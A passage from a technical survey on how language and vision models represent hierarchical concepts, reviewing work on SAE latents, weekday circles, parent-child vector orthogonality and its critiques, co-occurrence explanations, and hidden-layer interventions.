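| Plants | 82.4 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
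| Food | 80.1 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| Events | 71.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 61.1 |

Random baselines scored 45 to 50 on attributes and 33 to 51 on "is a" relations. A simpler method based on averages scored 50 to 68 on attributes and 51 to 67 on "is a" relations. It did worse than Xiong's method in every case except "is a" relations between plants in Mistral 7B, where it scored 60.5 and Xiong's method scored 57.1.

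These scores are good evidence that the models' vectors contain much of the information needed to order concepts. However, the attribute scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. The fitted directions are also probes, which can detect that a dog is an animal without showing which vector the network adds for "dog".

The results for meets are less convincing. Xiong defines a meet as having all the attributes of both concepts, but the formula in the tests takes the lower of the two scores on each attribute, which keeps only what the concepts share. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra.

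### Features with several parents

Something like a meet also appears among SAE latents. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with a method that can assign each latent no parent, one parent or several. The method assigned one parent to 5,421 latents and more than one to 1,670, so 23.55% of latents with parents had more than one. Nearly two thirds of all latents had neither parents nor children.

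One latent, active on references to appellants (people who appeal against a court's decision), came close to being the overlap of its three parents. One parent responded to appellate language, another to forms of the word "appeal", and the third to the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active in 442 of the 484 places where the child was. The child was active in 98.7% of the places where all three parents were, but in at most 38.4% of the places where any one parent was.

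The vectors supported the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues measured how well the parents' combined contribution matched the child's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A tree could have kept only one parent, and the best single parent scored 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.55 for all three.

The share of latents with several parents depends on the method's thresholds. A language model judged a sample of these relations from descriptions of the latents and rated 75% of them meaningful, so some may reflect only shared activity. The identity for parents and children also holds for several parents, since we can subtract a multiple of each parent's direction from the child's direction and add it to that parent's strength. This leaves the child's direction even less determined than with one parent.

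### The days of the week

The circle of days is also hard to fit into a tree. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call such a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis. Sibling features in a tree can be reducible in the same way as the breeds.

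Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2, a small language model, and found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century. The circle of days did not separate cleanly into two independent features, because its two axes shared about 0.95 bits of information however they rotated it.

Larger models also use such circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. When Engels and colleagues moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average, the answers shifted. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole vector.

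They also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence against this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

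Uncertainty between two days also left the gaps empty, because it moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. The days therefore behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are already discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

Seven separate states fit a tree in which "day of the week" has seven children. But they don't fit the strict geometry of Nguyen and colleagues, in which siblings are equally far apart, because seven equally distant points need six dimensions and the circle lies in a plane. On a circle of radius 1, the distance between neighbouring days is 0.87, and between days three steps apart it is 1.95. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes a looser geometry that can accommodate the circle. Each category has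 a parent feature, which marks that the category is present, and a low-dimensional space that contains its children. For the days, that space could be the plane of the circle, where the distances between days reflect their order.

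## The test of parent and child vectors at the output layer

In geometric refinement, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular difference vector. Researchers can test this claim by measuring the angles between vectors. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt. It studies the last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector into probabilities for the next token. At that step, simple algebra gives the effect of any vector on any word.

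### Output vectors and whitening

The model stores an output vector, γ(y), for every token y in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of each output vector with the final activation vector, h. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its dot product. For two tokens y₁ and y₀, this means

log(P(y₁) / P(y₀)) = h · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a vector v to h changes this log ratio by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was. Park and colleagues could therefore calculate how a concept's vector affects the output from the stored vectors, without running the model.

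The model's behaviour does not determine the angles between output vectors. Suppose two output vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and h is (3, 1). The dot products are 4 and 2. If we double the first entry of every output vector and halve the first entry of h, the dot products are still 4 and 2, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the output vectors are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A claim that output vectors are perpendicular therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

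In earlier work, Park and colleagues had proposed coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, have perpendicular vectors. They estimate these coordinates by whitening the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄).

Here γ̄ is the average output vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the entries of the output vectors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The activation vectors receive the opposite transformation, so the model's probabilities stay the same.

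### A vector with a length

The next step is to define the vector for a concept such as "animal". Park and colleagues require that adding it to the activation vector makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not change the balance between mammals and birds, because it would then be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". This requirement fixes the vector's dot products with all the words:

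1. Take two animal words, such as "dog" and "sparrow". Adding the animal vector must not change their log ratio, so the vector has the same dot product with both.
2. For the same reason, it has the same dot product with any two words that are not animals, such as "kettle" and "car".
3. The dot product must be higher for animal words than for other words. Only differences between output vectors affect the probabilities, so we can move the origin to make the lower value 0.
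4. Let b be the dot product of an animal word with a vector of length 1 in this direction. Park and colleagues give the animal vector the length b, so its dot product with every animal word is b², which is also its own squared length.

So dividing a word's dot product with the vector by the vector's squared length gives 1 if the word names an animal and 0 otherwise.

The predicted right angle follows from these scores. Write a for the animal vector and m for the mammal vector. The difference vector, m − a, has these dot products:

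| Word | Dot product with m − a |
|---|---|
| Mammals | ‖m‖² − ‖a‖² |
| Other animals | −‖a‖² |
| Everything else | 0 |

Adding m − a therefore shifts the balance between mammals and other animals without affecting the balance among the remaining words. It is the vector for the contrast between mammals and other animals. By definition, adding a must not change that contrast. In the whitened coordinates, the vector that changes a contrast is supposed to be parallel to the one that separates the words on its two sides, so a must be perpendicular to it:

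a · (m − a) = 0.

By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖m‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖m − a‖², so narrower concepts have longer vectors. Applying the theorem at each level also shows that successive difference vectors, such as "mammal" minus "animal" and "dog" minus "mammal", are perpendicular. The earlier vectors (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) follow this pattern.

The proof assumes that every concept has such a vector and that whitening gives the right coordinates. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models come close to meeting these assumptions.

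### Results for 957 concepts

Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet and collected the vocabulary words that fall under each. Their main model was Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and output vectors with 2,048 entries. They estimated each concept's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the average of the vectors for the concept's words and gives less weight to directions in which those vectors vary widely.

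They first checked whether the vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and used it to score the remaining 30%. These unseen words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, as the theory predicts. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the unseen words also scored close to 0. A vector estimated from some animal words therefore gives high scores to other animal words, which would not happen if the category were arbitrary.

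They then calculated the effect of adding a vector of length 1 for a contrast between two parents, such as "animal" minus "plant". The table gives the mean change in the log ratio over all word pairs, with the standard deviation:

| Contrast added | Change between the two parents' words | Contrast one level down | Change between the two children's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
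| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The changes between mammals and reptiles average almost zero, but their standard deviation of 1.22 means that many individual pairs do shift. These calculations used the same words that Park and colleagues used to estimate the vectors, so the table partly measures how well the estimates fit those words.

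For their main test, Park and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each parent's vector and the difference vector. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and they found the same for verbs, for successive difference vectors and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. When they centred Gemma's output vectors without whitening them, the similarities were no longer close to 0.

### Nonsense categories that pass

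In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object to this dependence on whitening. They argue that whitening a space with thousands of dimensions makes almost everything almost perpendicular, so the result is no evidence of how the model represents hierarchy. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

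Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on material that should not show the pattern. They used emotions as one set of categories, including the opposites joy and sadness, and five lists of about 100 unrelated words each as another, with words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They also replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. In all three cases, the plots resembled those for animals.

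*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains the result with a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, whose whitened vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". It then divides the bleggs into three kinds with one member each. The letter a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". These categories are made up, but the vectors are supposed to satisfy Park and colleagues' theorem.

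As printed, they do not. The post defines the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c and the lant vector as a. The dot product of the blegg vector with the difference vector is then

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2,

when it should be 0. The sum also breaks the rule for lengths, since each blegg would score 1/3 instead of 1. Defining each category's vector as the mean of its members repairs both problems. The blegg vector is then (a + b + c)/3, with a squared length of 1/3, and

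blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The other relations hold too. The blegg vector is perpendicular to "lant" minus "nant", and so is "blegg" minus "rube". If we add a parent for all six letters, the successive difference vectors are also perpendicular. Adding "blegg" minus "rube" raises the log ratio of a to d by 2/3 and leaves that of a to b unchanged, which matches the pattern in the steering table. The objection is therefore sound when the vectors are means.

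Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but the letters pass for a reason that doesn't require perpendicular vectors. Suppose every word in the parent category has the same dot product with the parent's vector, equal to that vector's squared length. The average of any subset of those words then has the same dot product, and subtracting the parent's vector from the average makes the dot product exactly 0. This holds whatever the words mean, as long as the child's words also belong to the parent and all have the same dot product with the parent's vector.

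Park and colleagues also conclude, in an appendix to their final paper, that a right angle is no evidence of meaning when the parent's vector and the child's vector come from the same words. Their example is a "child" made up of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a "parent" that contains those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". When the words have random vectors, the averages of the two sets satisfy the predicted relation almost exactly.

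### Joy and sadness

The emotions example is weaker than the nonsense-word example. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions but found them unrelated. Replying to an earlier version of the critique, Park pointed out that the critics' plot showed joy words in a plane defined by "sadness" and "all emotions", without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, the cosine similarity between joy and sadness was 0.22. The similarity between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so the relation predicted for a parent and child does not hold between these two siblings.

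The critics later asked instead why individual joy words do not have negative scores for sadness. Park and colleagues answered by email that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, according to a comment by one of the critics under the earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. This is a reasonable answer for next-word prediction, since either emotion could follow "she was overcome with". The critics were still concerned that steering a model towards joy would not steer it away from sadness.

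Park and colleagues also predict that the vectors of categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Golechha and colleagues found simplices for the nonsense lists too, which is unsurprising, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. A reader who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. Park replied that, besides the shape, the theory predicts that the words of each category should gather at its corner, though he acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

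### What each control can show

Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the final paper includes several. The third column of the table gives the value expected for each one if all output vectors were random and almost perpendicular to each other, calculated with plain averages instead of the discriminant method. The last column gives the results that Park and colleagues report for Gemma-2B.

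| Parent and child | Words used for each vector | Expected cosine with random vectors | Cosine in Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | All | About 0 | About 0 |
| Shuffled output vectors | All | About 0 | About 0 |
| Real child, random parent | All | About −0.7 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled output vectors | Separate 70% samples | −0.14 to −0.24 | About −0.2 |
| Real pairs | Separate 70% samples | −0.14 to −0.24 | About 0 |

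The first two rows show the same situation as the six letters. Consistent made-up categories always pass the test, because every word in the child is also in the parent. Passing therefore doesn't distinguish real pairs from made-up ones.

The third row has the opposite problem, because a randomly chosen parent is almost certain to fail the test. If the child vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated and perpendicular, c − p is not perpendicular to p, because it contains −p. When c and p have equal lengths, the cosine similarity between c − p and p is −0.71. Park and colleagues present this row as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the right angles, and it does refute the simplest form of that objection. But it shows only that the test can distinguish a category that contains the child's words from one that does not, and the test would make the same distinction with the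 invented categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses a similar baseline with shuffled parents, which has the same limitation.

For the last two rows, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. About 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. With random vectors, these shared words score 1 on the parent's vector on average, and the other 30% score about 0 because random vectors are nearly orthogonal. The child's average therefore scores 0.7, and the difference vector points slightly away from the parent. Their cosine similarity is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 if it has a fifth. Sampling alone would produce roughly the value of −0.2 that Park and colleagues describe as highly nontrivial in so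 many dimensions.

The last row is informative because it is the only one in which Gemma differs from random vectors. Real pairs stay close to 0 even though 30% of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample, so the missing words must still score close to 1 on the parent's vector. This answers the claim that the pattern is trivial, because real categories pass the test without the overlap in words that invented categories require.

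However, this largely repeats the first experiment, in which unseen words scored close to 1. It adds that the words of a narrower category, such as mammals, have about as much of the animal component as animals in general. The test is not specific to "is a" relations, because any group of words with a common component should pass together with any subset that shares the component equally, whether or not the subset is a kind of the larger group. The result also doesn't show that the model has a special way of handling hierarchy, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found that vectors built from a simple model of word co-occurrence also pass.

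### Similarity between siblings

Another of Park and colleagues' results does not depend on shared words in this way. They compared the cosine similarity of every pair of noun vectors with the distance between the two concepts in WordNet. Concepts that are close in WordNet, including siblings such as bird and mammal, had similar vectors. After shuffling, the vectors of parents and children were still similar, but those of siblings were almost perpendicular.

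The match with WordNet distance is stronger evidence that Gemma's vectors reflect the taxonomy than the right angles are. In the six-letter example, if each category's vector is the mean of its members' vectors, "blegg" and "lant" have a cosine similarity of 0.58 simply because a is a member of both. The siblings "lant" and "nant" share no members, and their cosine similarity is 0. Any similarity between real siblings must therefore come from the output vectors themselves.

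The match between cosine similarity and WordNet distance is weaker evidence for the particular geometry of parents and children. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two concepts is the parent. A model that organised words by topic would also give similar vectors to words with related meanings. Park and colleagues present the match as heatmaps, which show a clear resemblance but do not measure how much of the similarity WordNet distance explains.

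The similarity between siblings also conflicts with the exact form of the theory. Park and colleagues predict this similarity because the bird and mammal vectors both contain the animal vector. But under their rule for lengths, every word that is not a mammal, including every bird word, must score 0 on the mammal vector. The estimated bird vector is a weighted combination of bird words, so it should be perpendicular to the mammal vector, like "lant" and "nant".

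The right angle can hold even when this rule fails. For example, if all mammal words are at (2, 1) and an equal number of bird words are at (2, −1), the average animal is at (2, 0). The difference vector for mammals is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0) as predicted. But the mammal vector's dot product is 5 with mammals and 3 with birds, so birds score 0.6 for "mammal" instead of 0. Gemma's vectors probably resemble this example more than the exact theory. Park and colleagues' test of non-members would not have revealed the difference, because it used random words, few of which are closely related to the concept.

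### From the output layer to a dictionary

Park and colleagues conclude that separate sparse autoencoder latents for animal, mammal and bird would have heavily overlapping directions, which may be hard to disentangle. They suggest looking instead for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", which they expect to separate cleanly. The parent would be perpendicular to each difference vector, but the difference vectors of siblings need not be perpendicular to each other. For example, those for "lant" and "nant" have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

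The test applies only to concepts defined by a set of single tokens, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness this way. It also applies only to the final layer, because whitening the output vectors gives coordinates for that layer alone. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, as an open question.

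## Where the hierarchical geometry comes from and whether models use it

Next-token prediction does not directly reward a model for arranging words in a tree. Researchers have therefore asked why the output vectors show signs of a tree, whether the hidden layers contain a similar structure, and whether the model uses it.

### Words that occur near each other

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart derive the arrangement from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They measure this with

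M = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1),

where r is how often two words occur near each other, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. M is 0 when r is 1, rises to 1 when r is 3, and never exceeds 2.

They counted pairs of nouns within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia and compared M with the distance D between the nouns, which is the number of links between them in a tree built from WordNet. On average, M fell roughly exponentially:

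f(D) = αe^(−βD), with α = 1.967 and β = 1.235.

This gives 0.57 for words one link apart (such as "animal" and "bird"), 0.17 for two links and 0.01 for four. Words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as unrelated words would (r ≈ 1.8), while words four links apart occur together about as often as unrelated words. Individual pairs deviate from these averages.

The step from counts to vectors relies on word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. In a simplified version of word2vec, training makes the dot product of two words' vectors match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. A formula for M therefore determines the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them.

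### An example with seven words

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a small tree. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". We can describe the arrangement of their seven vectors by its main axes. The first axis is the direction in which the vectors have the largest total squared component. Each later axis is the direction with the largest remaining total that is perpendicular to all earlier ones. The formula for f gives these values:

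| Axis | What it separates | Total squared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (all seven words have the same sign) | 3.47 |
| 2 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |
| 5 | Mainly "organism" from the four narrowest words | 1.73 |
| 6 | Plant, bird and fish from animal, flower and tree | 1.20 |
| 7 | Plant and animal from the other five words | 1.06 |

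Two theorems explain the pattern. Both assume a perfectly regular tree in which M depends only on distance. By the first theorem, every axis can be chosen either to distinguish levels of the tree or to contrast the two sides of a single branching point, with a value of zero for every word outside that branch. This follows from symmetry. "Flower" is as far from "bird" as from "fish", so an axis contrasting bird with fish gives it a value of zero.

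The second theorem also assumes that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest axis then gives all words the same sign. The main contrast at a broad branching point is at least as large as the main contrast at a narrower one, so broad categories separate first. This ordering applies only to the main contrast at each branching point, so axis 6, a second contrast between the plant and animal branches, can come after the finer splits.

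### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the predictions, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They measured how much the space spanned by the largest predicted axes overlapped with the space spanned by the largest observed ones. They compared spaces rather than individual axes because tied axes, such as 3 and 4 above, can appear in real data as any mixture of the two.

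Word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors both matched the predictions better than the same vectors with shuffled labels, even when the labels were shuffled only among the 15 words within each tree. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 root words, the result held for most roots. The word2vec result mainly confirms that M is close enough to the formula, because Nava and Wyart calculated those vectors directly from M. The Gemma result is more informative, since Gemma's training did not use M.

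The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, although still better than shuffling. That test used only the name of the concept as input, such as "Cat", and a full sentence might give different results.

Vectors calculated from f alone also pass Park and colleagues' test of parent and child vectors, although the right angles are not exact even without noise. The shuffled-parent baseline adds little evidence, but Nava and Wyart drew separate 70% samples of words for parent and child, and random vectors should fail that version of the test. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the only right-angle result that random vectors do not reproduce.

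### What this implies about a mechanism

Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry in language models "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". This follows from their finding that simple word counts produce the same pattern.

Nava and Wyart go further in their closing statement, writing that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments do not establish this, because they show that co-occurrence is a sufficient cause in a simple model but not that it is the only cause in Gemma. Nava and Wyart also say that their theory applies directly only to vectors like those of word2vec, and that extending it to the training of transformers (the type of network behind current language models) remains a challenge.

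In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) made the simplifying assumption that training can give each context any vector. They found that the geometry of the word vectors then depends on which words can follow which contexts. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the largest axis separated plants from animals and the second largest separated mammals from other animals. Under a further simplification, they showed that networks learn the larger axes first, so broad distinctions would appear earlier in training.

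On this account, text doesn't need to state the categories. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses artificial training data in which every sentence links a made-up entity to one of its properties and none names a category. The tree is present only in the pattern of which entities share which properties. If the data included a label such as "is an animal", it would be one more shared property.

### Linear maps from child to parent

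Park and colleagues left the hidden layers as an open question. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchy in the hidden layers of four models. They used trees of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including names of several tokens such as "Eastern Asia". Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, has four steps:

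1. Take the child's activation vector s from one layer and the parent's vector o from a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 12 and 21.
2. Approximate the model's computation between them by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. W is the average effect of small changes in s on o, estimated from eight examples. Each domain and each level of the tree has its own map.
3. Run the map backwards from each parent, using an approximate inverse of W. This gives a direction in the child's layer for a concept such as "part of Japan".
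4. Scale that direction to length 1.

To measure accuracy, they took the dot product of a child's vector with every candidate parent's direction and checked whether the right parent scored highest. They tested the maps on parts of the tree that they had not used for fitting. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

They also tested interventions. To make the model place Paris in Germany instead of France, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the vector for "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany" at every layer. An intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

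The table gives accuracy followed by intervention success, both in percent, for items that all four models had answered correctly without any intervention:

| Model | Locations | People | Organisations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 | 69 / 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 | 53 / 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 | 62 / 19 |
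| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 | 58 / 12 |

Both scores were highest when the inverse map kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,072 to 5,120 in these models' activation vectors. Category membership therefore takes up a small part of the space, but much more than a single direction.

Research topics were the weakest domain, and lack of knowledge doesn't explain this. Interventions in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for about a third of the topics that this model answered correctly, but for only 12% of those that all four models answered correctly. Part of the problem may be the classification, which places computer science under physical sciences. For one topic, the method placed computer science under social sciences, which counted as an error.

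The results also depend on the prompt. Replacing the multiple-choice questions used in the main experiments with example sentences of the form "X is a Y" raised the success rate for research topics in Llama 3.2 3B from 17% to 34%, counting only topics the model had answered correctly.

Qwen3 14B is the other weak case. For organisms, the method found the right parent 80% of the time, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear. They could also be linear but lie along directions that this method did not find.

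### What a successful intervention adds

Geometry shows only that information is present in a vector. A successful intervention shows that the rest of the network responds to it.

A direction can reveal a concept's parent without having much effect on the model's answer. Sakata and colleagues also fitted maps in one domain and tested them in another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but intervention success fell sharply and was close to zero for some. In the domain of people in Llama 3.1 8B, a simple average of the children's vectors identified the right parent 47% of the time but changed the answer only 10% of the time, compared with 89% and 65% for the full method.

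The interventions do not show that the features are geometrically nested. They replace one parent with another at a single level, such as India with Japan. A model could pass this test whether its direction for "in Japan" contains its direction for "in Eastern Asia" or the two are unrelated. A more specific test would change a town's country from India to Japan and check whether the model also changes its region from Southern to Eastern Asia.

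In some errors, the method's answers at different levels contradict each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) but also among fish. It placed the Chinese city of Leping correctly in Eastern Asia but also in India. Each level has its own map and nothing in the method forces the answers to agree, so these errors may come from the maps rather than from the model.

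Sakata and colleagues also report that the five domains have similar shapes. On a measure of how points cluster and form loops, the average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may come from the processing, because the domains' vectors had passed through the fitted maps while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model.

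Another way to test whether models use categories is to see how they generalise. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) studied whether models extend a new property from a category, such as birds, to its members, such as sparrows. A model could do this by using the fact that a sparrow is a bird, or because the two concepts are similar. Behavioural tests and interventions indicated that these explanations are not mutually exclusive. Correct inferences about sparrows are therefore not enough to show that a model relies on a stored tree.

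### Parent and child angles in 44 models

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between parent and child concepts in 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by the average vector of its members, after whitening, and took the relations between concepts from WordNet. Averaged over layers and concepts, the cosine similarity was about 0.72 between parent and child, about 0 between the parent and the difference vector (child minus parent), and about −0.30 between the difference vectors of siblings. The pattern held at every layer.

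Some of these values could follow from the definition. Suppose that a parent's members are simply all the members of its children, in equal numbers. The parent's vector p is then the average of the n child vectors, and the difference vectors add up to zero:

(c₁ − p) + (c₂ − p) + … + (cₙ − p) = 0.

Because the difference vectors sum to zero, their components along the parent p average exactly zero, whatever the concepts are. Taking the dot product of the sum with itself shows that the difference vectors of siblings must also point away from each other on average. If they all have the same length, their average cosine similarity is −1/(n − 1) for n children. The measured value of −0.30 lies between the values for four children (−0.33) and five (−0.25).

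The similarity of 0.72 between parent and child does not follow from the definition. With four unrelated children of equal length, it would be 0.50. For it to reach 0.72, the children must have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with each other. The table compares these cases with the measurements, including a control in which Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random, unrelated concept.

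| Case | Child and parent | Difference vector and parent | Difference vectors of siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, real parents | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Calculated, parent is the average of four unrelated children | 0.50 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Calculated, parent is the average of four children with similarity 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Measured, random concept as parent | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |
| Calculated, unrelated parent and two siblings with similarity 0.46 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

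Like the random parents in Park and colleagues' test, this control doesn't rule out averaging as the cause, but it does provide independent evidence that siblings are similar. If all vectors have the same length, the value of 0.73 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.46 between siblings, compared with 0 for unrelated concepts.

If a parent class has its own separate examples, such as pictures labelled only "mammal", the definition no longer forces the right angle, so measuring one would be evidence that the parent lies near the centre of its children. The right angle and the negative sibling value are therefore more informative the less the parent's examples overlap with its children's. The similarity of siblings is informative regardless of the overlap.

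Shang and colleagues also compared models with each other, and averaging doesn't explain those results. They used one set of concepts to rotate one model's vectors to match another's, then tested the match on other concepts. The vector from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", pointed in similar directions in both models. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two vision models and 0.49 for a language model paired with a vision model. When they compared individual images and captions instead of concepts, untrained networks gave values near zero.

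Most of these pairs of concepts were not parents and children, so the agreement shows a shared layout but not a shared tree. It also bears on where the layout comes from. The vision model DINO was trained on images without captions, so word co-occurrence cannot have shaped it directly. Yet its layout matched Llama 3 8B's about as well as did that of CLIP, which was trained with captions. A broader version of the theory might still apply, in which things of the same kind look alike and appear in similar scenes, just as their names appear in similar sentences.

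### Categories in a vision model

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for broad categories among the latents of ordinary SAEs. They trained one SAE with 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a later version of DINO, using the vector that summarises the whole image. The images came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are all WordNet concepts.

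For each latent, they listed the classes that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet category containing all of them. The latent's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activated it. Coverage is 1 for a latent active on all whales and nothing else, and close to 0 for one active on only a whale and a teapot.

At layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven of ImageNet's roughly 59 bird classes, a coverage of only 0.119. By layer 36, 90 latents had a coverage of 1, meaning they responded to every class in a multi-class category, such as whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships. Olson and colleagues' measurements show that later layers match the hierarchy better, although they say in their discussion that early layers do.

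These results show that a flat dictionary can contain latents for parent categories even when neither the vision model nor the SAE received labels. But 90 latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, and perfect coverage is easiest for small categories such as whales, which include only two ImageNet classes, grey whales and orcas. Members of such categories also look alike, so visual similarity could explain the latents without any tree. The study covers one model and includes no interventions.

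Coverage also describes each latent separately, so it does not show whether the whale latent stays active when a narrower latent for orcas is active. Grandien and colleagues treat this co-activation as a separate requirement for a meaningful hierarchy, and found that absorption systematically lowers the quality of hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data.

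## What ordinary sparse autoencoders do to nested features

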